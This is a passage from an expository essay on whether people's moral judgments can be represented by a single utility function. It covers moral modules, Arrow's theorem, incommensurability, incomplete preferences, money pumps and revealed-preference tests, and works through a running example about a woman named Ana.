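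Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation extends this approach to seven kinds of behavior: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments of these behaviors. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Pacific islands of Chuuk, where people admired someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others. This looks like a conflict between two behaviors on Curry's list, in which people put bravery ahead of respect for property. The records show that people in very different places value all seven behaviors, but they can't show whether seven separate systems are responsible.

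Cosmides also coauthored the war study by Guzmán and colleagues, which proposes that the mind combines the results of its systems in a temporary rightness function. She therefore accepts that people have many moral modules but denies that this leaves them without a ranking.

### Rules, outcomes and imagined agreement

A newer theory also describes several systems, but they share one purpose. Levine, Chater and colleagues argue in *Resource-rational contractualism* that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit everyone involved. Ideally, everyone would bargain together, but this takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts.

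Suppose Ana has a spare room for a month, and her cousin, a colleague and her brother have asked for it. She could talk it over with them. She could save time by imagining what they would agree to. She could estimate how much each would benefit and weight their interests in a way that people already accept. Or she could apply a rule such as "first come, first served", which requires almost no thought. Levine and colleagues expect people to use the more laborious methods when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. People may also want to reopen a question if they expect a new bargain to leave them better off.

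Judging an act by what people would have agreed to can give a different answer from both following rules and maximizing total benefit. In one experiment, Levine and other colleagues described a man who could earn a large sum by painting his neighbor's house blue while the neighbor was away and couldn't be contacted. A rule against interfering with other people's property would forbid it, and a calculation of total benefit might allow it even if the neighbor got nothing. Subjects tended to think it was acceptable if the man gave the neighbor a big enough share of the money, which suggests they were asking what the neighbor would have agreed to.

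To show how bargaining differs from maximizing total benefit, Levine and colleagues imagine two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to maximize the product of their gains compared with having no deal. That product is highest when each person gets five tokens (5 × 10 = 50). Giving the first person six and the second four lowers it to 48 (6 × 8).

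If this theory is right, a rule and a calculation of benefits are two ways of estimating the same thing, so when they conflict, at least one is wrong. Levine and colleagues think this largely unifies what other psychologists describe as systems in conflict. They admit that the theory doesn't cover some moral judgments, including objections to victimless acts and the duty to care for one's own children. Few obligations feel stronger than that duty, even though infants have no bargaining power. The theory can therefore unify only some of the modules that other researchers propose.

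### Measuring the conflict

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, tried to measure what happens when two moral considerations conflict. They varied each dilemma in two ways. Killing one person would either save five lives or only spare people a trivial discomfort, and participants had to decide either whether to carry out the killing or whether to stop one that an assistant had already arranged. The consequences and the rule against killing favored the same answer in half of the versions and conflicted in the other half.

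In an earlier model of such experiments, called the CNI model, people respond to consequences with probability C. If they don't, they respond to the moral norm with probability N. If they do neither, they just lean toward action or inaction. The consequences always prevail when people respond to them, so nobody in the model can be torn. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's new version, the CNIS Conflict model, lets people notice a conflict. They can then leave it unresolved and skip the question, or resolve it in favor of the consequences with probability

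C / (C + N).

For example, if C is 0.3 and N is 0.6, a person who resolves the conflict will decide by the consequences a third of the time and by the norm two thirds of the time.

In an experiment with 1,013 people, participants felt about two points more torn on a seven-point scale when the consequences and the norm conflicted. They skipped about 13 percent of these dilemmas when the instructions encouraged skipping, and 2 percent when the instructions discouraged it. In another experiment, with 605 people, participants skipped more often and more slowly when there was a conflict, and those who had the option to skip were more confident in the answers they did give. Researchers who force people to choose may therefore be recording rankings that some of those people don't have.

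Another of their experiments tested whether people differ in their considered moral views. After answering the dilemmas, 787 people read arguments between fictional participants who had answered differently, and decided whose work deserved approval. About 54 percent consistently sided with the person who refused to sacrifice anyone, and 22 percent with the person who accepted the sacrifice. Another 10 percent accepted it only if the death was a side effect of saving the others, not the means. The remaining 14 percent had no strong leaning, but stood out for thinking that people are obliged to make costly sacrifices for distant strangers.

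Some of these results count against Greene's theory. People who refused to sacrifice anyone also noticed the conflict, so they weren't simply reacting to an alarm, and reading arguments for both sides didn't turn most people into utilitarians. But the utilitarian group was more likely both to notice conflicts and to resolve them, which fits Greene's view that utilitarian judgments come from a more deliberate process.

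All four groups responded to whether the death was a means or a side effect, though only one endorsed that distinction. John Mikhail has argued that the distinction is part of an innate moral module. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer describe two other explanations, in which the distinction affects how people think about causes or intentions in general, and their moral judgments then draw on that thinking. If either is correct, some of what looks like a moral module is ordinary reasoning about causes or intentions.

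The new model predicted people's answers better than the older ones. But every model compared had separate processes for consequences and norms, so the experiments don't show whether a model with one process would do as well. The formula for resolving conflicts is also compatible with a utility function. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the same formula for someone who has a single value for each option but chooses with some randomness. A person who saves the five a third of the time could have two systems that each control some of the choices, or a single ranking and some randomness in choosing.

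### Whether harm explains everything

Kurt Gray and his colleagues reject the idea of many moral modules. They think all moral judgment depends on perceiving harm, in which someone acts intentionally and causes damage to someone vulnerable. In their view, people disagree about what is wrong because they see different victims. A believer may think blasphemy damages souls or weakens the community, while an atheist sees nobody getting hurt.

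The obvious counterexamples are acts that people condemn although they seem to have no victim, such as consensual incest between adults who use contraception. In 2014, Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested such cases and found that people did see victims in them, and saw them more readily when they had to answer quickly. If people only invented victims afterwards to justify themselves, they should have seen more victims when they had more time. Gray also argues that experiments on sanctity often use bizarre stories, so what looks like a separate moral system may be a reaction to the strangeness of the stories.

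Defenders of separate systems reply that harm and impurity follow different rules. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found that good intentions excuse harm much more than they excuse impurity. People have a good deal of sympathy for someone who poisons a friend by accident, but are less forgiving of someone who sleeps with a sibling without knowing they are related. In a study of attitudes to suicide, Joshua Rottman, Deborah Kelemen and Young found that people explained their disapproval in terms of harm, but concerns about purity predicted it better. People may also judge an act wrong first and see harm in it as a result, even if this takes less than a second.

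The evidence seems to favor more than one system, though Gray is probably right that perceived harm is involved in more judgments than his opponents first thought.

Even if he were right about all of it, Ana would not automatically have a single ranking. She would still have to compare damage to a body with damage to a friendship or a soul, and she can't do that just by calling them all "harm".

### How three rankings can fail to make one

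Separate moral systems could leave Ana without a ranking of who should get her spare room. Her cousin has just lost his home, her colleague has an exhausting commute, and her brother wants a change of scene. The colleague asked first, her brother second and her cousin last. Suppose her care module responds to need, her fairness module responds in this case to the order of asking, and her loyalty module responds to how close she is to each person.

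Care ranks the cousin first, then the colleague, then the brother. Fairness ranks the colleague first, then the brother, then the cousin. Loyalty ranks the brother first, then the cousin, then the colleague. If a majority of modules decides each comparison, the cousin beats the colleague, the colleague beats the brother, and the brother beats the cousin. Ana's three concerns produced the same kind of circle on Saturday.

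Nobody has shown that modules vote, so this would be a minor curiosity if another rule could avoid the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a very large class of rules can't. He was writing about societies, but Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied his theorem to a single person in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. Applied to Ana, Arrow's conditions are:

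- The rule works for any combination of rankings that her modules might produce.
- If every module ranks one option above another, so does Ana.
- Her ranking of two options depends only on how the modules rank those two.
- No single module gets its way in every comparison, whatever the others favor.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of modules, no rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a complete and transitive ranking.

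Ana can have a ranking if she gives up one of the conditions. She could let care decide everything, but then she would turn her brother away for any stranger whose need was slightly greater. She could give each option two points for every module that ranks it first and one for every module that ranks it second. That breaks the third condition, because the comparison between two options can then depend on another option. It also doesn't help here, since all three people get three points. Or she could rank one option above another only when all her modules agree. That would never lead her in a circle, but her modules don't all agree on the order of any two of these people, so she couldn't rank them.

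The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the first condition. A voting rule has to handle every combination of preferences because voters can prefer anything, but moral values are more constrained. Given the facts about the three people, a module that didn't favor the one without a home would not count as care. A rule for combining values therefore doesn't need to handle every combination that Arrow considered. This is a good reason not to treat his theorem as proof that nobody can have a moral ranking. But it helps Ana only if the troublesome combinations never come up, and her situation with the spare room seems realistic.

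Actual circles in people's preferences may also have another cause. *A Puzzle About Sacred Values Part II* (Philosophy Talk, 2019) discusses the anthropologist Scott Atran's interviews with militants in Indonesia. They generally preferred a bombing that the attacker survived over a suicide bombing, and a pilgrimage to Mecca over the bombing he survived, but they preferred the suicide bombing over the pilgrimage. Atran concluded that sacred values needn't be transitive. Philosophy Talk suggests instead that the militants switched between two transitive value systems. On this reading, they saw a suicide attack as a tactic that lost a soldier when they compared it with another bombing, but as martyrdom when they compared it with a pilgrimage.

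On this explanation, the options being compared determine which system applies, so there is no vote among the systems. This is plausible but untested. The interviews are also weak evidence that any one person has circular preferences, because they show only what the militants generally chose in each pair. A group's preferences can be circular even if each member has a consistent ranking.

### Comparing strengths

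Arrow's conditions allow Ana to use only the order in which each module ranks the options. She might do better by using the strength of each module's response as well. Suppose the modules give these scores:

| Who gets the room | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Total | Total if loyalty is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Colleague | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Brother | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

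The colleague has the highest total, and the ranking no longer goes in a circle. But a module's utility numbers have no natural unit. Doubling all the loyalty scores doesn't change the loyalty module's preferences, even among lotteries, but it gives the room to Ana's brother. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that adding strengths doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless the strengths are comparable. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help either, because it shows that the modules have weights but not what the weights are.

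One way to fix the scales is to give every module the same range, from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best, as in the table. But the range depends on which options are available. Suppose an arsonist also asks for the room. He asked on the same day as the cousin, and Ana is no closer to him than to her colleague, so he scores 0 for both fairness and loyalty. But he scores −1 for care because he might burn down the building. To fit care back into the range from 0 to 1, Ana must change its scores to 1 for the cousin, 0.8 for the colleague, 0.5 for her brother and 0 for the arsonist. The colleague's total is now 1.8 and the brother's is 2.0. Ana's brother gets the room because an arsonist asked for it, which violates Brown's dominance condition and makes no moral sense.

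Ana could instead measure how strongly she feels, as psychologists can by asking people or recording how much they sweat. But if Greene is right that reasoning about outcomes is less emotional than the reaction against pushing someone, this method would give outcomes too little weight simply because they arouse less feeling. Researchers using the CNIS model measure strength by how often each process determines people's answers. This puts consequences and norms on one scale, but it measures how much influence they have, not how much they should have.

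An advantage of Nash's bargaining solution is that its result doesn't depend on the units. Levine and colleagues use it for bargains between people, but the arithmetic works for modules too. Suppose the room stays empty if Ana can't decide, and every module scores an empty room at −1. Her cousin's gains over an empty room are 2, 1 and 1.4, which multiply to 2.8. The products are 3.2 for her colleague and 3.0 for her brother, so the colleague has the largest product and gets the room. If we double all the loyalty scores, including the one for an empty room, all three products double and the colleague still gets the room.

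The result now depends on how the modules score an empty room instead. If loyalty is almost indifferent between leaving the room empty and giving it to a colleague, and scores an empty room at −0.2, the products are 1.2 for the cousin, 0.64 for the colleague and 1.8 for the brother, so the brother wins. Loyalty has gained bargaining power because it loses little if the modules fail to agree. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem between people, where a worker with no alternative may agree to terrible pay, and many think this unjust even though both sides gain. It is hard to see why Ana's duties should depend on which of her modules loses least from an empty room.

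The senses combine different signals without this difficulty. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch together, they give more weight to whichever sense is more reliable, as Marc Ernst and Martin Banks showed in 2002. Those weights can be correct because the object has an actual size, and misjudging it can make people drop the object. Moral modules would also need something to estimate, perhaps the agreement that people would reach in an ideal negotiation. Ana could then learn from other people's anger that she was giving their interests too little weight.

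But Levine and colleagues expect the weights to vary between settings. A kindergarten teacher puts his pupils' needs far above his parents' at work, and does the opposite when he visits his parents for the holidays. He could have a single utility function that takes his role into account, or a separate one for each role. The difference would matter if a pupil called him for help during the holidays and he had to decide which role he was in.

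Ana could also set the scales herself by asking how much one improvement is worth compared with another, as she did with her brother's care and her promise. If her answers are consistent, she has a common scale, no matter how many modules produced them. If they are inconsistent, or if she has no answer, learning more about her modules won't give her a common scale.

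## The view that some moral values cannot be ranked against each other

A person may be unable to say how much one value is worth compared with another because they are tired or lack facts. But some philosophers think that in certain cases the person would still have no answer if they knew everything relevant, because neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. Many philosophers call such options incommensurable.

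This view often starts from value pluralism, which holds that there are several basic values and that they can conflict. Its best-known defender, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, argued that people value things like liberty, equality and justice for their own sakes, and that no society could have all of them in full. He disliked grading every value on one scale because it made moral decisions look like calculations a person could do with a slide rule.

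Berlin's pluralism doesn't settle whether Ana has a ranking. The decision analyst's table started with two separate values and still produced one total for each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* also states that pluralism alone doesn't make options incomparable, so pluralists need a further argument to show that they are.

### Regret after the right choice

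In his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", Bernard Williams argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. If Ana believes both that the move is on Saturday and that it falls on a weekday, finding out the date removes one of those beliefs. But when she acts on one of two conflicting desires, the other remains, and she may still miss what she gave up. On his view, Ana can correctly conclude that she should go to her brother and still have an obligation to her friend.

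Williams also had to answer an argument that such conflicts are impossible. Suppose Ana ought to help her brother and ought to help her friend, but can't do both. It seems to follow that she ought to do both. But nobody is obliged to do the impossible, so at least one of the obligations must not be real. Williams replied that two separate obligations don't add up to an obligation to do both things, so each can be real even though Ana can't meet them both.

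People report feelings of the kind he described. In a study of hypothetical dilemmas, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves for a decision without thinking a different one would have been better. A military nurse who served in Afghanistan remembered being ordered to leave while he was treating a casualty. He had sworn one oath as a soldier and another as a nurse. He took out the drip and felt guilty, even though he believed this was the best decision available.

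A person can rank one good above another, choose it, and still regret losing the lesser one. Thomas Hurka has argued that this regret can be rational, and James Griffin thinks people feel it when the chosen option can't replace what they lost. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream may take two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still be sorry to miss the chocolate. She wouldn't be sorry to miss a single scoop of vanilla, because the two scoops would give her everything it offered.

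Regret can also be overwhelming when only one value is at stake. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. The children's lives don't represent different values, and the two options may be exactly equally bad. Some people judge both options in a dilemma wrong, but they could still rank them, just as a voter can think two candidates are dishonest and still prefer one. Williams gives a good reason to think that Ana's obligation to her friend remains after her decision, but that obligation could still rank second.

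### A small improvement that settles nothing

In 1986, Joseph Raz gave an argument for incomparability that doesn't depend on feelings. He imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But the improved legal career doesn't seem better either, so the original two can't be equally good. Chang (2002) calls this the small-improvement argument in *The possibility of parity*.

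Moral choices can have the same pattern if a person's weights are imprecise. Suppose an aunt left Ana $10,000 to help the family. Plan X gives it all to the cousin who lost his home, and plan Y divides it equally among her five cousins. X scores 8 out of 10 on care and 2 on fairness, while Y scores 3 on care and 8 on fairness. Ana thinks the weight on care should be between 0.4 and 0.7, with the rest on fairness, but she has no reason to favor one number in that range over another.

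If the weight on care is w, X is worth 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, and Y is worth 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w. X is worth more than Y only if w is more than 6/11, or about 0.55. Ana accepts some weights above that and some below it, so she can't rank either plan above the other.

Now suppose a charity offers to add a little to what the cousin receives under plan X, which raises the plan's score for care to 9.

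| Weight on care | X | Improved X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

The improved X beats the original at every weight. But it beats Y only if the weight on care is above 0.5, so Ana still can't rank it against Y. With a larger improvement, to 9 on care and 5 on fairness, X would beat Y at every weight she accepts.

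### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Ana might not know which weight is correct, just as she might be unable to tell which of two distant hills is higher. The small-improvement argument assumes that the improved X isn't better than Y, but it could be better even if she can't see that it is.

Others, including John Broome, attribute such cases to vagueness. The word "bald" has no sharp boundary, so for some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. "Better" may be vague in the same way. On this view, either the first plan is better, the second is better, or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Believers in incomparability think all three possibilities are plainly false. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) treats these as the two standard interpretations of Raz's example, and Ana's range of weights fits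 either.

Broome's main argument depends on a controversial principle about comparisons, and several philosophers have found counterexamples to that principle. Another, simpler argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that words can be vague, whereas incomparability is an additional assumption.

Chang agrees with Raz that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good, but she denies that this makes them impossible to compare. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. She imagines a series of sculptors from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't make two things impossible to compare if they were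 comparable before. If she is right, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

A small change in one score can leave Ana unable to rank the plans. If X scored 5.5 on care, Y would be better at every weight she accepts. If X scored 5.6, it would be slightly better than Y at a weight of 0.7, and she could no longer rank them. Chang could say that the plans were now on a par. But if a tenth of a point can stop Y from being better, it is hard to see why it couldn't also stop the plans from being comparable.

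Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity in terms of rational preference. X is better than Y if a rational person must prefer X, and the two are on a par if a rational person may prefer either. On this reading, Ana could reasonably adopt any weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

Options on a par violate completeness just as incomparable ones do, so whether Chang is right hardly affects the question about utility functions. It matters more for what Ana should do, because Chang thinks people can choose rationally between options on a par but not between options they can't compare. Amartya Sen sets a weaker requirement for rational choice, and would let Ana choose any plan that isn't worse than some other plan.

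### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. They remarked, in a passage Karni and Vierø quote, that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable. Defenders of the axiom often reply that people have to choose in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) answers that people recognize indecision in themselves, so a theory of their tastes, as opposed to their choices, should allow for it.

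In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the assumptions of the expected utility theorem. He showed that, under fairly weak conditions, someone with gaps in her preferences can still have a utility function that never contradicts the preferences she has. But the function also ranks pairs that she doesn't rank. For example, a weight of 0.5 gives the original plan X 5 points and plan Y 5.5, although Ana has no preference between them.

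Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of functions. Suppose a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but may be incomplete. Then there is a set of utility functions such that she considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

expected value of u for p ≥ expected value of u for q, for every function u in the set.

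Ana's set contains one function for each weight from 0.4 to 0.7. She ranks the improved X above the original because every function does, and she has no ranking of X and Y because the functions rank them differently. Each function is one way of filling the gaps in her preferences. If the set contained only one, she would have an ordinary utility function. *The shape of incomplete preferences* points out that the mathematics is harder when a person's probabilities are also incomplete, because dropping completeness from the usual axioms is then not enough.

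Requiring every function to agree has an odd consequence for risky choices. Suppose plan Z scores 5 on both care and fairness, so it is worth 5 at every weight. Ana can't rank it against X, which is worth between 4.4 and 6.2, or against Y, which is worth between 4.5 and 6. But a fair coin toss between X and Y has an expected value of 5 + 0.5w, which is at least 5.2 at every weight she accepts, so she must prefer the toss to Z although she doesn't prefer either of its outcomes to Z. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that anyone whose rankings have gaps across a rich enough range of outcomes must either allow preferences like Ana's or give up independence, and recommends exploring theories that give up independence.

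### Whether gaps can cost money

Gaps in a ranking might lead someone to pay for nothing, as circular preferences can. Suppose Ana has committed the money to plan X. Her bank offers to switch her to plan Y for free, then back to X for $5. She could accept both offers without going against any of her preferences and end up with her original plan and $5 less. But she could just as well refuse the second offer, so the bank can't count on getting her $5.

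*Money-Pump Arguments* has a version that is harder to escape. Ana again starts with plan X, and the bank makes up to four offers:

1. She can pay $5 to settle on plan X, and the offers end there.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $10 to settle on plan X.
3. If she refuses again, she can have plan Y for free.
4. If she refuses that too, she can pay $5 for plan Y or keep plan X for free.

Assume that she has no preference between plans X and Y even when one of them costs up to $10. At the last step she might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her paying $5 for Y when she could have had it for free, and it couldn't get her anything she prefers to a free Y. So she would accept the third offer. At the second step she would then be choosing between X for $10 and Y for free, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer is therefore risky, because she could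 end up paying $10 for X instead of $5, and she couldn't get anything she prefers to X for $5. So she pays the $5, though she could have kept X for free by refusing every offer.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, suggests a rule that would protect her. Once she has turned an option down, she never chooses anything she considers worse than it. If she turns down Y for free, she won't later pay $5 for it, so she can safely refuse the third offer. If she refuses to pay $5 for X, she won't pay $10 for it, so she can also safely refuse the first offer.

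Resolute choice, the proposed escape from the money pump for circular preferences, could require Ana to act against her own preferences. Thornley's rule never does, provided that her preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. The rule could do so only by stopping her from taking an option worse than something she had turned down, when she liked the remaining option even less. Everything still available would then be worse than what she had turned down, and she would have foreseen this and kept the better option.

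The rule conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open to Ana should matter. But that assumption is less convincing when her preferences don't settle the choice, because she needs some way to choose. Other critics say that someone who follows the rule has completed her preferences without admitting it, since once she has turned down X she behaves as if she preferred Y to X with a fee. This objection is partly right, but the preference she seems to have depends on which offer she got first, so her behavior still doesn't reveal a ranking she had all along.

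For Gustafsson, completeness requires only that Ana can rank any two options when she compares them. She doesn't need a view on every possible pair in advance, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. But she has already compared X and Y and still can't rank them.

This disagreement matters a lot because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, although Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences does not.

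### Absolute priority and taboo trade-offs

Someone who says that no amount of money is worth a life may mean that lives take absolute priority, which Griffin calls trumping. This person can still rank every option by how many lives it saves, using money only to break ties.

If outcomes are certain, an ordinary utility function can often represent the absolute priority of one value over another. Suppose Ana puts care before fairness and scores each option on both values, using whole numbers from 0 to 10. Multiplying the care score by 11 and adding the fairness score ranks her options correctly, because one more point of care adds 11 to the total, while fairness can add at most 10.

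The difficulty comes from risk, as it did when Ana refused to endanger her brother's life for any lesser good. This function assigns 0.55 to a 5 percent chance of one extra point of care and 1 to a guaranteed extra point of fairness. But if care really has absolute priority, Ana must prefer the chance of extra care, however small. Replacing 11 with a larger number doesn't help, because a small enough chance will still be worth less than 1. Her preferences here are complete but violate continuity, whereas her preferences about the aunt's money satisfied continuity but were incomplete.

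Some people refuse to compare companionship with money at all. Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, which most people would find insulting. He thinks that people who put a price on companionship aren't capable of having it. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because that would make anyone who chose the money irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

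In 1997 Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock called comparisons that people consider wrong to make "taboo trade-offs". In Fiske's theory, people follow different rules in different relationships. They may share freely with family, take turns with friends and trade with strangers, and they object when someone applies the rules of trade to family. In a later experiment, Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital director who had to choose between spending money to save a boy's life and spending it on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys who both needed a transplant, they thought better of him for taking his time.

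A refusal to compare two options is weak evidence that they cannot be ranked. People may be able to rank them but refuse because they think the comparison would reflect badly on their character. Berman and Kupor found that people who were firmly against causing a child's death would still make trade-offs when they could not avoid causing one.

### Telling conflict from indifference

Someone who can't choose between two options may be torn between them or indifferent, and a single utility function can represent both cases as a near tie. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish these cases with a model that adds up the evidence for each option separately. They built the model to study automated systems that learn people's moral preferences by asking them to choose between pairs of options.

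In the model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. Each priority adds its weight, multiplied by the size of the advantage, to the tally of the option it favors, X or Y. The person is indifferent if the two tallies add up to very little, and conflicted if they add up to a lot but neither has a big enough lead.

Suppose Ana's scores run from 0 to 1 and her weight on care is exactly 0.55, leaving 0.45 for fairness. X is ahead by 0.5 on care, so its tally is 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. Y is ahead by 0.6 on fairness, so its tally is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, only 0.005 lower. Two other plans differ by just 0.02 on each value, one slightly better on care and the other on fairness. Their tallies are 0.011 and 0.009, a difference of 0.002. A weighted total would show a tiny lead in both cases. But suppose Ana starts to care when the two tallies add up to at least 0.05, and can decide when one leads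 by at least a quarter of the sum. She is then conflicted about X and Y, whose tallies add up to 0.545, and indifferent between the other two plans, whose tallies add up to 0.02.

The small-improvement pattern appears here too. Raising X's care score to 0.9 increases its tally to 0.33, which is 0.06 more than Y's. The difference is only a tenth of their sum, and Ana is still conflicted. But she prefers the improved X to the original because it is better on care and no worse on fairness. Her weights are exact here, so imprecise weights aren't the only possible source of a gap.

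A defender of the utility view could say that X was ahead by 0.005 all along and that Ana should have chosen it. Flanigan and Si define a weighted total, but they don't claim that a person most prefers the option with the highest total.

They also looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 hedged, went back and forth or said that the choice was difficult at least once across three decisions. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," one said. The interviews show that people find such choices hard, but a person can hedge and still have a ranking.

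Flanigan and Si simulated people with known weights on five priorities to find out what is lost when undecided people are forced to answer. When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, went with their most important priority that clearly favored one side, or picked the candidate most like themselves. A program that treated every answer as a real preference misjudged the weights by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Its later choices lost only 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the value at stake on average, but 17 to 39 percent in the worst cases.

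The program learned the weights much faster when the simulated people could answer "undecided". At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights, which could be as large as 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. When people were forced to choose, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though they answered exactly as the program expected. When the program discarded undecided answers, the error was 0.34. Letting people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

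An answer of "undecided" is informative because it puts both an upper and a lower limit on the weights. If Ana accurately reports that she can't decide between the original X and Y, her weight on care must be between about 0.42 and 0.67. If she accurately picks X, it only has to be above 0.55. Real people's answers might be less informative than simulated ones, since real people could say "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking. Forced answers also did better in the simulations when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything.

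Some values don't show up in answers about single choices, because they concern a pattern of choices. Suppose Ana wants above all to divide two weekends equally between her brother and her friend, and slightly prefers seeing her brother. If someone asks her about one weekend on its own, equality gives her no reason to choose either person, because it depends on what she does with the other weekend. However many such questions she answers, she will reveal only her slight preference for her brother. A program that relied on her answers would send her to her brother both times, which by her own standards is close to the worst plan.

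## Do people's moral judgments pass tests of consistency?

Ana's answers about single weekends didn't show what she cared about most. A longer series of connected answers reveals more, because researchers can count how often the answers contradict each other. Economists developed the usual test for such contradictions, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), to study shopping.

### Two budgets that overlap

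In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied the method to generosity. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another student they couldn't identify. A token could be worth more points to one person than to the other, and each point was worth ten cents. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision, so giving cost real money.

In one budget, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if she kept it or 1 point to the other person if she gave it away. In another, each of her 40 tokens was worth 1 point to her or 3 to the other person. Suppose she gave away 35 tokens in the first budget and only 5 in the second.

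| Budget | Her choice (her points, other's points) | An option she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Giving is expensive | 15, 35 | 36, 28 |
| Giving is cheap | 35, 15 | 28, 36 |

In the first budget, she could have kept 12 tokens and ended up with 36 points for herself and 28 for the other person, which is better for both than 35 and 15. She chose 15 and 35 instead, so she must rank 15 and 35 above 35 and 15. In the second budget, she turned down 28 and 36, which is better for both than 15 and 35, and took 35 and 15. She must therefore rank 35 and 15 above 15 and 35. No utility function can fit both choices if extra points for either person always make an option better.

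GARP extends this reasoning to chains of choices. Choosing A when B was available shows that A is at least as good as B. If a person's choices show that A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, GARP requires that she never choose C from a budget that would have given her A with something left over. The economist Hal Varian, building on work by Sydney Afriat, showed that choices from budgets like these satisfy GARP exactly when a "well-behaved" utility function could have produced them. With such a function, more of either good is always better, and a person who has little of one good requires at least as much of the other in exchange for it as she would if she had plenty.

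The test needs assumptions of this kind. Without them, a function that gave every option the same number would fit any choices, because someone who is indifferent between all the options could choose any of them. But the assumptions can be false. Andreoni and Miller let some students lower the value of everyone's points, including their own, and report that 23 percent had preferences that violated "more is better", which suggests envy or spite. Someone with such preferences could rank the options consistently and still fail GARP.

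Of the 176 students, 18 contradicted themselves at least once. Most of the contradictions would have disappeared if the student had changed a choice by a tiny amount, and only three students had serious ones. Among simulated students who divided their tokens at random, 78 percent contradicted themselves with eight budgets and 95 percent with eleven. The real students also gave more when giving was cheaper. On average they gave 8 of the 40 tokens in the first budget above and 12.8 in the second. *Giving according to GARP* (Eckel, 2021), a review of the experiment, compares this to the way shoppers respond to prices.

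The students were consistent in very different ways. Forty kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) found a similar range, from purely selfish people to people who maximized the total payoff. The selfish students passed the test as easily as anyone, so passing GARP doesn't show whether someone's ranking is a moral one. The students' own money was also at stake, so their choices mix what they thought was right with what they wanted.

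People don't always pass consistency tests, even when nothing moral is at stake. Andreoni and Miller mention an experiment by Reinhard Sippel with eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, in which 95 percent of subjects violated GARP. Most moral tests involve only two goods, and Ana may find it easier to be consistent about two people who need her than about eight.

### A war with a middle option

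Guzmán and colleagues asked people for moral judgments instead. In their war dilemma, country A is certain to beat country B. A can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which will kill soldiers on both sides, or bomb B's cities to end the war sooner, or combine the two. Subjects picked the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them.

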